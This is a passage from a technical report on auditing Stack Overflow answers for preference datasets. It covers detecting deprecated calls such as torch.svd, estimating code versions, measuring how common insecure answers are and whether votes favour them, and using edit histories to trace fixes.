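Code on Stack Overflow often lacks the import lines that show which library it uses. Zhou and Walker's tool, Deprecation Watcher, therefore collects clues about each call. If an answer contains `dialog.setContentView(R.layout.paused)`, the tool looks for an earlier line declaring `dialog` to find its type, `Dialog`. It also records the function's name, the number of inputs, the type of result and the question's tags. The tool also reads the code in the question, because answers often use variables that the asker defined.

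The tool then compares these clues with a list of all Android functions. Several functions may fit, so it reports a call as deprecated only if every function that fits is deprecated.

Zhou and Walker tested the tool on a March 2015 snapshot. From 638,756 documents about Android, they kept the 7,464 in which the accepted answer's code contained the name of a deprecated function and the page mentioned the function's class. They checked a random 200 of these by hand and found 86 deprecated uses. The tool identified 74 of them, or 86 per cent, with no false alarms. With only 74 detections, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

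The tool missed some deprecated uses in chained calls, such as `getDefaultDisplay().getHeight()`, because it could not identify the class `getHeight` belonged to. Other misses involved functions that a class inherits from another class. When the researchers used only the function's name and number of inputs, the tool found 52 deprecated uses and raised one false alarm. When they also used the class, it found 77 and raised no false alarms.

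The test shows that simple matching works for short Java examples, but Python is harder because its programs rarely declare the types of their variables. For example, pandas has removed the `append` method from its tables, but Python's ordinary lists still have one, so a search for `.append(` would flag many correct answers. The line `df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)` has two clues that it isn't using the list method. That method doesn't accept `ignore_index`, and it returns `None`, so assigning its result to `df` would be pointless. Together with a pandas tag on the question, these clues identify the removed method. Conventional abbreviations such as `pd` for pandas and `np` for NumPy also help.

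### Estimating the library version

An answer seldom names the version its author used, but its date and code set limits:

latest introduction of any feature used ≤ version < earliest failure of any call used

release date of the version ≤ date of the code

The formatted string `f"{name}"` needs Python 3.6 or later, while `print name` without brackets works only in Python 2. If an answer contains both, no single version can run all of it, and its author or an editor has probably combined code from different periods.

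An answer's date gives only the newest version its author could have used. The copied snippets that Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues traced were on average about two years old when they appeared on Stack Overflow, and the oldest were about five. For an edited answer, the relevant date is when the code last changed.

An auditor who has estimated the original version can run the code on both that version and the current one. Code that fails only on the current version has become outdated. Code that fails on both may have been wrong from the start, or it may be an incomplete fragment. The estimate also helps show which votes came before the change.

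### A worked case: torch.svd

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has two functions for singular value decomposition. This operation splits a matrix A into three parts, U, S and V, from which A can be rebuilt:

A = U · diag(S) · Vᵀ

Here diag(S) is a matrix with the numbers in S on its diagonal, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. An older answer might use `torch.svd`, much as in the example in PyTorch's own documentation:

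```python
u, s, v = torch.svd(a)
rebuilt = u @ torch.diag(s) @ v.t()
```

The code includes the library's name, so the function is easy to identify. According to the documentation of MindSpore, a competing library, `torch.svd` was deprecated in PyTorch 1.8.0, released in March 2021. PyTorch's documentation for version 1.12 warned that a future release would remove the function, and later documentation still includes the warning, so the function is deprecated but not removed. A checker that only flags code that fails would pass this answer. A checker that relies on runtime warnings might pass it too, because the notice is in the documentation, where PyTorch's *Deprecate in docs torch.svd and change svd -> linalg_svd (#57981)* added an upgrade guide.

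The replacement, `torch.linalg.svd`, differs in more than its name:

| | `torch.svd` | `torch.linalg.svd` |
|---|---|---|
| Default result | reduced | full |
| Setting that controls this | `some=True` | `full_matrices=True` |
| Third output | V | V already transposed (Vh) |

For ordinary real-valued matrices, a correct newer answer would be:

```python
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(a, full_matrices=False)
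rebuilt = U @ torch.diag(S) @ Vh
```

Suppose instead that the newer answer changed only the function's name. With a five-by-three matrix, the code stops with an error because the sizes no longer match. With a square matrix, it runs but generally gives the wrong result because it transposes the third output a second time.

The change of default can also exhaust the computer's memory. In Guglielmo's forum question *Difference of implementation between torch.svd and torch.linalg.svd*, the old function had handled a matrix with one column and nearly 279 million rows, but the new function failed on it. The full result would include a square matrix with 279 million rows and columns, taking up about 300 million gigabytes.

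To label a pair of these answers, the auditor should run both on the current version, with a square and a non-square matrix, and check that each rebuilds the original matrix. Comparing U and V directly would be misleading because different values can be equally correct. If both answers pass, the newer one should win because PyTorch advises against the function in the older one. The auditor should record the reason as "deprecated, still works", so that anyone relabeling only broken code can leave this pair's label unchanged. If the newer answer is the faulty rename, the older one should keep its win.

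### Cases that a table cannot settle

Old code is sometimes what the asker needs. Zhang and colleagues classified 63.8 per cent of their obsolete answers as "legacy", meaning still usable, for instance with older versions, although a newer answer might be better. In the Android study, two answers included an acknowledgement that they used deprecated functions, in both cases deliberately, to support older devices. In *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto, 2017), one respondent said that a deprecated function may be the only solution on an older version of Microsoft's .NET framework.

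The auditor should judge answers to a question about Python 2.7 against that version, unless the asker used it only because it was current at the time. In that case, today's version is the better standard. Sometimes the version appears only in the question's tags. A dataset that leaves out the tags then trains the reward model to prefer the old code without including the version that explains the preference.

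A function's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. PyTorch's *Change name for namedtuple return of torch.linalg.svd (#57181)* renamed one of the function's outputs from `V` to `Vh`. The developers gave no deprecation notice because that part of the library was still in beta. Code that reads `.V` fails after the change, but a table of deprecated functions has no entry for the rename.

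Other changes of behaviour produce no error. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so an old answer that uses `/` to count full boxes of items still runs in Python 3 but can return a fraction. Running the code on both versions with the same inputs can reveal this, if the inputs include a number that doesn't divide evenly.

The most common kind of outdated answer in Stack Overflow's survey is code that still works but for which a better method exists. This kind is also the hardest to detect. For example, Python's older way of inserting values into text, `"Hello %s" % name`, still works and is not deprecated, though many programmers now prefer `f"Hello {name}"`. Neither a test nor a table of replacements will tell them apart. A reviewer can consult the library's current tutorials, but still has to decide whether the newer form is better for the question or just more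 fashionable.

### When a person needs to decide

Automatic matching is enough when the code identifies one function, the function's failure on the current version is on record, and the question doesn't ask for an older version. Other findings need more care:

| Result of the check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Works on a version from its time, fails on the current one because of a removed function | Mark as outdated automatically |
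| Uses a deprecated function that still works; the other answer uses the listed replacement and gives the same result | Prefer the other answer automatically and record the reason |
| Uses a deprecated function with no listed replacement | Ask a reviewer |
| The call could refer to several functions, only some of them deprecated | Ask a reviewer |
| Fails on both the old and current versions | Ask a reviewer whether it is wrong or incomplete |
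| Runs on both versions but gives different results | Ask a reviewer which result the question requires |
| The question requires an older version | Repeat the checks on that version |
| Comments or dead links suggest a problem, but the code passes | Ask a reviewer |

An outdated winning answer isn't enough reason to reverse the label, because the losing answer may be outdated too. The auditor has to run the same checks on both answers, using the same version. If both fail, the pair isn't a reliable guide to current code.

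Zhou and Walker report that checking the code in a single answer by hand could easily take 30 minutes. A language model could do a first review, and *RAG-Reflect* (2026) applies a language-model agent to comments that call for changes to code. But language models can also suggest deprecated functions, so a reviewer should check their output against the library's current documentation.

The reviewers should spend some of their time on answers that passed every check, because only reviewing those can reveal how much the checks miss. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen winners that passed and finds none outdated, the true share of outdated answers among such winners is probably below 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 30 minutes per answer, the review would take 150 hours.

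## Finding security flaws in highly voted answers

Insecure code often runs on both old and current versions of a library, so an auditor has to search for it separately from outdated code. How much effort this search deserves depends on how common insecure answers are and whether readers tend to vote for them.

### Why insecure code earns votes

Suppose a Python program requests data from a company's internal server and stops with the error `certificate verify failed`. A certificate is a digital document that confirms a server's identity, and programs accept it only if they recognise the organisation that issued it. Here the company issued the certificate itself, so the program rejects it. A popular answer might suggest this:

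```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The error disappears and the data arrive. But the program now accepts any certificate, so an attacker who controls the Wi-Fi network can pose as the server and read whatever the program sends, including passwords. A safe answer keeps the check and tells the program to trust the company's own certificate:

```python
requests.get(url, verify="company-ca.pem")
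```

To use this line, the reader first has to obtain the file. Each safe answer also fixes only one cause of the error. An expired certificate or a wrong server address produces the same error but needs a different repair. `verify=False` silences the error whatever its cause, so the insecure answer can win votes from more readers than any one safe answer can.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, offer a similar explanation for the Java version of this code: many users voted for it because it is simple and gets rid of connection errors. They didn't ask the voters, but a laboratory study supports their explanation. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, 54 Android developers wrote security-related code under time pressure. Those who could use only Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who could use only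 books or only the official documentation, but their code worked more often than the documentation group's.

Voters may not know that the code in an answer is insecure. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, gave 27 people programming tasks to solve using Stack Overflow. The 16 who saw warnings on insecure examples and links to safer ones produced significantly more secure solutions than the other 11, and the warnings had no measurable effect on whether the code worked. A vote for insecure code is therefore weak evidence that the voter would still prefer it after learning about the flaw.

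Askers accept insecure fixes too. Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, read 497 threads from 2008 to 2016. In 9 of the 11 threads on encrypted connections, the asker had accepted an answer that trusted every certificate or every server name. Another 12 threads concerned cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. In five of these, the Spring framework's protection against the attack was causing errors, and the accepted answer switched it off. One asker wrote, "Adding csrf().disable() solved the issue!!!", but had no idea why Spring enabled the protection by default. These numbers are too small to give a general rate, but they show that an answer can earn acceptance by removing a safeguard.

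### Advice that became insecure

The old advice to store passwords as MD5 fingerprints looks like this in Python:

```python
hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker who has stolen the fingerprints can try them all in 21 seconds. Functions designed for passwords are deliberately slow:

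```python
hashlib.scrypt(password.encode(), salt=salt, n=2**14, r=8, p=1)
```

If this limits the attacker to 10,000 guesses a second, the same search takes about 242 days. The salt, a random value that differs for each user, prevents the attacker from testing one guess against all the stored passwords at once.

As computers became faster, the MD5 advice became more dangerous, but programmers kept giving it. Chen and colleagues found that answers using MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after attackers had exploited its weaknesses in the Flame malware. Meng and colleagues found insecure advice in three of the six accepted answers on password storage. One asker believed MD5 was the strongest of four common functions, when it was the weakest. Removing only the oldest answers would therefore not be enough here either.

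Some old answers were insecure from the start. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 in Chen and colleagues' sample, six used MD5, six trusted all certificates and four used version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Chen and colleagues attribute all three problems to discoveries in 2011 and 2012. That explanation fits TLS 1.0, but code that trusts all certificates never protected anyone from an impostor. An auditor measuring how labels change over time should record such code separately from advice that became insecure later.

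Lists of insecure practices also become outdated. Chen and colleagues counted TLS 1.1 as secure, but the Internet Engineering Task Force deprecated it in 2021. Some answers they labelled secure may therefore fail a current check.

### How common insecure answers are

Chen and colleagues began with 25,855 pieces of Java code that appeared to call security functions. They kept only pieces with a near-copy elsewhere on the site, to reduce the number and focus on influential code. They read the remaining 8,690 and labelled them using a fixed list of insecure practices. They found 953 groups of similar code that related to security. Of these, 587 contained only secure code, 326 only insecure code and 40 a mixture. The groups came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones, so 45 per cent were insecure.

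The rate depended heavily on the topic. Of the 505 answers about encrypted connections, 70 per cent were insecure, compared with 6 per cent of those about public-key encryption.

Other studies report much lower rates. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, labelled code from Android answers. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, reviewed C++ answers linked from GitHub files. For Python, *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) cites a study that searched for six insecure practices.

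| Code examined | Share insecure |
|---|---|
| Java answers that call security functions and contain duplicated code | 45% of 1,429 answers |
| Distinct pieces of Android answer code that call security functions | 31% of 1,360 pieces |
| C++ answers linked from GitHub | 5% of 1,325 answers |
| Python code blocks | 0.7% of 529,054 blocks |

The Java and Android figures are closer than they look because the Android study counted 342 pieces of code unrelated to security as secure, while Chen and colleagues left such code out. Without those pieces, the Android study's rate of insecure code rises to about 41 per cent.

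The share of code found insecure also depends on what a study counts as insecure. The two studies found similar rates for encrypted connections, where the main fault is plain, with 64 per cent of the Android code and 70 per cent of the Java answers insecure. For hash functions such as MD5, the rates were 4 and 29 per cent. One reason is that the Android team treated SHA-1, another old hash function, as secure because attackers could not easily exploit it, whereas Chen and colleagues counted it as insecure for passwords and signatures.

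Verdi and colleagues used a broader definition. Their most frequent category was "bad coding practices", and they also counted code that requests memory without checking whether the request succeeded. One of their examples is a function that generates random text but can pick the character that marks the end of a string, which cuts the text short. With 63 characters to choose from, this happens in about 15 per cent of ten-character strings, so a single test would usually miss it. C++ also allows memory errors that Java and Python largely prevent, so the rate of flaws in C++ answers can't be used to estimate the rate in Java or Python answers.

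The measured rate of insecure code also depends on whether a study counts code blocks or whole answers. In the Python study, 0.7 per cent of all blocks were insecure, but 9.8 per cent of accepted answers contained at least one insecure block. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated the work on newer data and found only 2.2 per cent.

The rate of these faults in a general preference dataset is probably far below 45 per cent. In the Android data, 744,166 answers contained code, but the search found only 1,517 pieces that called security functions. An auditor who read 1,000 random answers might therefore find two relevant ones. Searching first for functions that handle encryption, passwords, database queries, system commands and uploaded files is more efficient. The Java and Android studies covered only encryption and passwords, so their rates don't cover flaws such as SQL injection.

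### Whether votes favour insecure answers

Chen and colleagues found that insecure answers in their sample had a mean score of 14, while secure ones had a mean of 5. They conclude that readers can't use votes to identify secure answers. Their data support this conclusion but don't show that readers prefer insecure code.

A minority of insecure answers with very high scores must account for most of the gap between the mean scores. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups by rank, which limits the influence of extreme scores, and found no significant difference (p = 0.97). With samples this large, that means a randomly chosen insecure answer is about as likely to score below a randomly chosen secure one as above it.

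Insecure answers may have scored higher partly because more people saw them. Their threads averaged more than 36,500 views, compared with 18,713 for threads with secure answers. The mean score of insecure answers was 2.8 times that of secure ones. Dividing mean scores by mean views gives 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had had more time to collect votes.

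Random-number generation was the only topic with a significant difference in scores, with insecure answers averaging 21 and secure ones 1. But it supplied only about 2 per cent of the answers, and with five topics tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. In the Android study, secure answers scored higher, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 for insecure ones, even though the insecure ones appeared in threads with nearly twice as many views.

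Acceptance was no better than votes as a guide to security. Askers had accepted 38 per cent of the secure answers in the Java sample and 37 per cent of the insecure ones.

The answerer's reputation may be a slightly more useful sign of security than Chen and colleagues suggest, though it is far from a guarantee. They stress that 34 per cent of the answers by highly reputed users (71 of 208) were insecure, but the rate among everyone else's answers was 47 per cent. The paper's introduction gives a different count for highly reputed users, 26 of 72, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

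Comparing answers to the same question would be a better test, because they share a topic and a page. A hypothetical example shows why this matters:

| Question | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | one, with 60 points | three, with 40 points each |
| Little read | three, with 4 points each | one, with 2 points |

The insecure answers have a mean score of 30.5, and the secure answers have a mean score of 18. But within each question, every secure answer scores higher than every insecure one, so a preference dataset built from these questions would contain only labels that favour secure code.

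No published study appears to have made this comparison for votes and security, though there may be enough material for one. A 2019 study by Fischer and colleagues used a trained classifier to match insecure Java code with secure code that served the same purpose, and found a match for 99.4 per cent of the insecure examples. But the matches could come from anywhere on the site, so the number of usable pairs within single questions is unknown.

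### Insecure code in apps and open-source projects

In a 2017 study, Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps for code that closely matched examples on Stack Overflow. They found insecure examples in 196,403 apps, or 15 per cent. One example, which accepts every certificate, accounted for 180,388 of those apps.

That total overstates the influence of answers. Most matches were with code in questions, where askers often post the faulty program they want to fix. Only 40,786 apps contained code that matched an answer, whether secure or insecure. A match also doesn't prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, since the developer and the poster could both have used a third source.

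Insecure answers whose code appeared in the most apps had a mean score of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for those whose code appeared in the fewest. Insecure answers with a warning in the comments averaged 15.5 points, compared with 6.2 for those without one, probably because widely read answers attract both votes and warnings. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that readers have voted down an answer that has a warning.

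In the C++ study, Verdi and colleagues found 99 vulnerable pieces of code in 69 answers, and 2,859 links to those answers from files on GitHub. Since a link doesn't prove that the file contains the flaw, they checked 287 files and found the flaw still present in 253. They reported 174 cases to the developers and received 15 replies. None of those who replied disputed the weakness, but eight kept the code because they believed attackers could not reach it.

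### Making fragments readable for an analyser

A static analyser usually needs code that follows the grammar of its language. Answers often contain fragments, or text copied from an interactive session:

```text
>>> resp = requests.get(url, verify=False)
>>> if resp.ok:
...     save(resp.text)
```

Removing the prompts and adding the missing import makes this readable as Python:

```python
import requests
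resp = requests.get(url, verify=False)
if resp.ok:
    save(resp.text)
```

The code still doesn't define `url` or `save`, but the analyser doesn't need them because it doesn't run the code. For Java, the auditor may need to put the fragment inside a class and a method. If the answer uses `(...)` to stand for omitted code, the auditor can replace it with a comment. The auditor should keep the original text and log every change, so that a reviewer can tell whether an alarm was caused by the original code or by a change.

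Analysis will still fail on some fragments. The 2017 Android study used a tool that fills in missing types, and it could process 85 per cent of the answer code. Most failures came from broken syntax or from ordinary text mixed with the code. The auditor should count these failures separately for winning and losing answers, because otherwise the group with more unreadable code will look safer than it is.

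### Choosing an analyser

Two measures matter when choosing an analyser. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real flaws, and recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. *Analyzing the Impact of Copying-and-Pasting Vulnerable Solidity Code Snippets from Question-and-Answer Websites* (2024) tested how both change when an analyser receives less code. Solidity is a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers built an analyser for incomplete code and ran it on whole files, then on single functions, then on small groups of statements:

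| Code supplied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 92.3% | 77.4% |
| Functions | 96.0% | 71.5% |
| Small groups of statements | 98.3% | 59.3% |

Recall fell because the shorter fragments lacked the context that made a statement dangerous. The high precision may not hold for forum answers, because every extract in the test contained a known flaw. Most forum answers contain none, so an analyser has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

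In the same test, one rival tool reached 97.0 per cent precision on whole files but only 31.4 per cent recall. It would suit an auditor who wants to change labels automatically and can accept missing many flaws. A tool with higher recall is better for estimating how common insecure answers are, provided that someone checks its alarms.

The analyser also has to check the settings passed to a function. Chen and colleagues studied ten groups that mixed secure and insecure examples, and in every group the two kinds called the same functions but differed in the settings they passed. For example, `AES/ECB` and `AES/CFB` both select AES encryption, but ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns. A search for the function's name would not distinguish the two examples.

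To find other flaws, an analyser must follow a value through the program. For example, an author may write an encryption key into the code several lines before using it. The classifier from the 2017 Android study used only the words and symbols in the code, while the 2019 classifier also used the connections between statements. Given one insecure and one secure use of a key, the 2019 classifier ranked them correctly 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the 2017 classifier.

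Simple text patterns are easy to build but leave many answers unclassified. Rashidi (2026) used them in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* to check 117 Stack Overflow answers with positive scores. Of the six Python answers on password storage, one matched the pattern for a strong function and one matched the pattern for a weak function, so at least four matched neither. An auditor should record unmatched answers as "unknown", not "secure".

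Language models can provide a second check. *SPLASH* (2026) describes a method that compares the probability a model assigns to the code during a security review with the probability it assigns during a style review. The method chose secure code from several candidate programs in 74 per cent of cases and ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58 per cent of insecure programs. The test used complete programs written by language models, so the method's accuracy on forum fragments may differ.

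### Checking the alarms and estimating the misses

A security warning can describe the code correctly but misstate the risk. MD5 is unsuitable for passwords, but it can still detect accidental damage to a file. Disabling protection against cross-site request forgery can be reasonable for a service that browsers never use. Some answers quote insecure code to warn against it, and others offer it only for testing.

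Reviewers need written rules for these cases before they start. In the C++ study, three trained reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team settled disputed cases by discussion and majority vote, and the review took 868 hours. Reviewers should also work without seeing the vote scores or which answer won, so popularity can't influence their judgement.

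To estimate the total number of insecure answers, the auditor needs two random samples, one from the answers with alarms and one from those without:

insecure answers = flagged × share that are real + unflagged × share that are insecure

Suppose an auditor runs the analyser on the winning answers in 10,000 pairs from security-related questions, and it flags 600. A reviewer checks 200 of these and confirms 150, or 75 per cent, so an estimated 450 of the 600 are real flaws and 150 are false alarms. The reviewer then reads 400 of the 9,400 unflagged winners and finds eight insecure ones, or 2 per cent, which suggests that the analyser missed about 188.

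The estimated total is 638 insecure winners, of which the analyser found 71 per cent. This estimate rests on only eight cases, so the true share of insecure answers among the unflagged ones could plausibly lie between 0.9 and 3.9 per cent, or about 80 to 370 misses. Reading more unflagged answers would narrow this range far more than checking more alarms.

### Comparing winners with losers

The auditor should then scan the losing answers with the same tool and rules. Comparing the total number of flaws on each side can mislead, because one long answer may contain many. *Just another copy and paste?* (2024) compared Stack Overflow answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, and found 302 flaws in the Stack Overflow code and 248 in ChatGPT's. But the difference was not statistically significant when the flaws were compared question by question (p = 0.25).

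For preference data, it is simplest to record whether each answer has at least one serious flaw and sort the pairs into four groups. Continuing the example, after review the 10,000 pairs might look like this:

| | Loser insecure | Loser secure |
|---|---|---|
| Winner insecure | 340 | 300 |
| Winner secure | 200 | 9,160 |

Insecure answers make up 6.4 per cent of winners and 5.4 per cent of losers. The difference is larger among the 500 pairs with exactly one insecure answer, which are the only pairs that can show which kind of answer voters favour. The insecure answer wins 300 of them, or 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If votes had no connection with security, the expected share would be 50 per cent.

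Age could still produce this result. Suppose older answers win 65 per cent of the time whether or not they are secure, and the insecure answer is the older one in 80 per cent of the 500 pairs. The insecure answer would then win:

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

That is almost the observed 60 per cent, even though it assumes no preference for insecure code. The auditor should therefore calculate the share separately for pairs in which the insecure answer is older and pairs in which it is newer. If age alone explains the result, the two shares will be about 65 and 35 per cent, which average 50. An average clearly above 50 would suggest that something other than age helps insecure answers win.

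This check doesn't work on pairs selected by Stanford's rule, because the winner is never the older answer. The auditor would have to return to the snapshot and compare all of each question's answers, including the pairs the rule left out.

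## Using edit histories and comments to see what changed

Sorting pairs by age works only if the auditor knows when the code last changed. An answer's edit history shows this, and comments sometimes explain the change. The snapshots include both, but linking an edit to a particular piece of code takes some work.

### Rebuilding the versions of a code block

The official snapshots store each version of an answer as a single text. If an answer has three code blocks and an editor changes the second, the history contains the whole new version but doesn't show which block changed. An open dataset called SOTorrent adds this information for the entire site.

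To build SOTorrent, Baltes, Dumani and colleagues (2018) first kept the records in which the content of a question or answer changed and dropped changes to titles and tags. They then used the formatting to split each version into text blocks and code blocks, treating short pieces of code within a sentence as text. A program linked each block to its predecessor in the previous version.

An identical block in the previous version is the first choice as predecessor. If there is none, the program turns overlapping four-character sequences into numbers, keeps a selection of these as the block's fingerprints, and compares the two sets:

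similarity = 2 × shared fingerprints / (fingerprints in old block + fingerprints in new block)

The program can link two code blocks if their similarity is at least 0.23. If the old block has 40 fingerprints, the new one has 50, and they share 18, the similarity is 0.40 and the program links them. If they share only 8, the similarity is 0.18 and the program treats the new block as unrelated. When several blocks qualify, the program compares the neighbouring blocks and then the position in the answer.

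Baltes and colleagues compared 134 measures of similarity on 600 histories they had checked by hand. The combination they chose found 99 per cent of the true links between code blocks and made a false link in 7 per cent of the cases where none existed. But a thoroughly rewritten block can fall below the similarity threshold, so an important security fix may look as if one block was deleted and another added. If a block's history ends at an edit, the auditor should compare the whole answer before and after the edit.

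New releases of the SOTorrent dataset stopped in December 2020. According to *The SOTorrent Dataset*, the project's web page, the maintainer can work on it only sporadically. The maintainer had paid personally for the copies hosted on Google's BigQuery database service and has removed them. The program that builds the dataset is public, so an auditor can run it on a newer snapshot.

### Matching votes to versions

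With the vote dates in the snapshots, an auditor can assign each vote to the version that was on the page at the time:

score of a version = upvotes − downvotes between its date and the date of the next version

Here is a hypothetical answer about looking up a user in a database:

| Version | Date | Change | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March 2012 | first version, open to SQL injection | 96 | 2 |
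| 2 | 9 June 2013 | clearer explanation, same code | 204 | 8 |
| 3 | 17 May 2016 | safe query | 24 | 1 |

The answer's score is 313. Versions 1 and 2 contain the same code, so the auditor should combine their points. The unsafe query then has 290 points, about 93 per cent of the score, although it is no longer in the answer. The safe query has 23.

Suppose a rival answer from 2014, never edited, has a score of 120 and gained 40 of those points after the fix on 17 May 2016. The edited answer has a much higher total score, but the rival has gained more since the fix. The edited answer already had far more points at that time, so it probably had the better place on the page. Its smaller gain is therefore fairly good evidence that recent readers prefer the rival.

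Votes have a date but no time of day, so the auditor should set aside those cast on the day of an edit. Automatic edits also need care. On 20 June 2020, Stack Overflow changed its formatting rules, and a script adjusted 338,622 questions and answers for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code.

Baltes and colleagues found that 80.6 per cent of first edits happened on the day the post appeared, too early to cause much trouble because most votes could not have arrived yet. But 9.7 per cent came more than a year later. A post's score was also almost unrelated to its number of versions (a rank correlation of 0.09), so an auditor can't assume that popular answers have been kept up to date.

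### Turning a fix into a preference pair

Like the GitHub changes in Themis, an edit that repairs a flaw can supply a preference pair without any votes, with the new version as the winner. Take this C code, which copies a user's input into a space for 16 characters:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

If the input is too long, `strcpy` keeps writing into the memory that follows, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. An editor might replace the second line:

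```c
char name[16];
snprintf(name, sizeof name, "%s", input);
```

This version stops when the space is full. The two answers have the same author and almost the same wording and length, so a reward model can learn little from the pair except the difference in the code.

The later version isn't always better, though. In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 3,645 edited snippets in which a static analyser had found weaknesses. The number of weaknesses fell in 1,218 snippets, rose in 541 and stayed the same in 1,886. Always preferring the last version would have favoured the one with more weaknesses in 31 per cent of the snippets where the number changed.

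The auditor should keep a pair only if the analyser finds the flaw in the old version but not in the new one, and the new code still performs its intended task. The last condition is needed because deleting the flawed code would also remove the analyser's warning.

A real fix may also be partial. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* includes a snippet from January 2013 that failed to close files in two places and to release memory in another. In July 2020 an editor fixed the two file problems but apparently not the memory problem. The later version should be preferred to the earlier one, but the auditor should record the remaining flaw so that nobody uses the code as an example of secure code.

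The text around the code can reveal the label. Editors often add a note such as "Edit: fixed the security hole", and a model trained on pairs of old and edited answers could learn to prefer answers that contain the note. Baltes and colleagues found that the code changed while the text stayed the same in only 6.1 per cent of post versions. The auditor should remove these notes or place the old and new code in the same surrounding text.

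### How often users fix security problems

In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel examined edits up to June 2022 and found an average of 1.66 edits per code snippet. This average seems to leave out snippets that nobody edited, because the extended version of the paper lists a minimum of one edit for every language. The paper also reports 1.94 million snippets in answers about C and C++, with 2.34 million versions in total, which works out to only about 0.2 edits per snippet.

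Editors can leave a short message explaining a change, but 69 per cent of the 13.7 million code edits had none. A classifier marked 549,863 messages as relevant to security, which is 4 per cent of all the code edits and 13 per cent of those with a message. Jallow and Bugiel warn that the classifier relies on keywords and may produce many false positives.

It also marked 8.1 per cent of 49 million comments as security-relevant. These comments appeared on 3.13 million posts, and 98,139 of those posts (3 per cent) had an edit with a security-relevant message. Some editors will have fixed a problem without leaving a message. If edits without messages concern security as often as those with messages, the share of posts with a security edit could be about three times as high, which would still leave roughly nine in ten without one.

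The overlap is small in the other direction too. Of the 514,666 answers with a security-relevant edit message, at most 19 per cent also had a security-relevant comment. An auditor who searches only the comments will miss most of the answers users edited for security reasons.

### Which comments lead to edits

Jallow and Bugiel cite work by Soni and Nadi (2019) showing that comments can prompt updates, but a comment's timing is weak evidence that it prompted an edit. Baltes and colleagues looked at comments made on days when the post was also created or edited. Of those closest to an edit, 47.9 per cent came before it and 52.1 per cent after it, typically within about 20 minutes either way. Comments after an edit may be reactions to it. The gaps are short partly because the study considered only events on the same day.

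To decide whether a comment led to an edit, the auditor must check that the edit changed what the commenter complained about. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a commenter pointed out within five minutes that an answer's code could write past the end of a buffer, and the author fixed it more than two months later. In another, a commenter called the use of `strcpy` "a very serious security vulnerability", but nobody changed the code.

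Offering repaired code may work better than a warning. Zhang and colleagues wrote fixes for 40 randomly chosen answers with weaknesses and proposed them as edits. The community adopted 25 (62.5 per cent). With so few answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the researchers were specialists who prepared each fix by hand. Still, the result suggests that many flaws remain because nobody has fixed them, not because authors want to keep their code.

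A fix on Stack Overflow doesn't reach people who have already copied the code. Jallow, Schilling, Backes and Bugiel studied this problem in open-source software in 2024. According to Jallow and Bugiel's summary of the work, developers who reuse a snippet without following its updates miss later security fixes. An auditor who finds the same code in a GitHub project shouldn't take that as independent evidence that the code is sound, because the project may have copied a version that Stack Overflow users later fixed.

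### Repeating the C and C++ study

Jallow and Bugiel tested whether published findings about insecure code still hold on newer data. They reviewed 42 studies, revisited six, and found that the results of four had changed substantially. They attribute much of the difference to change on Stack Overflow, but their own figures support a different explanation for several of the largest shifts.

In the first study, Zhang and colleagues took C and C++ snippets of at least five lines and scanned every version of each with Cppcheck, a widely used static analyser. Most of its alarms (129,395 of 154,198) were syntax errors, which they discarded because forum code is often incomplete. They checked 100 of the remaining alarms by hand and found 85 correct. Votes did not help in spotting the flaws, since the median score was zero or one regardless of how many weaknesses an answer had.

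Jallow and Bugiel repeated the study with a snapshot from June 2022:

| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2018 | 2022 |
| Snippets of five lines or more | 724,784 | 938,643 |
| Snippets with weaknesses | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Weak from the first version | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Never revised | 69% | 80.6% |
| Improved after one revision | 30.1% | 3.1% |
| Improved after three or more revisions | 41.8% | 7.4% |

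The last four rows are percentages of the snippets with weaknesses, and the final two cover only those with the stated number of revisions. Jallow and Bugiel conclude that a larger share of the site's snippets is now vulnerable and that revisions improve security far less often than the original study suggested.

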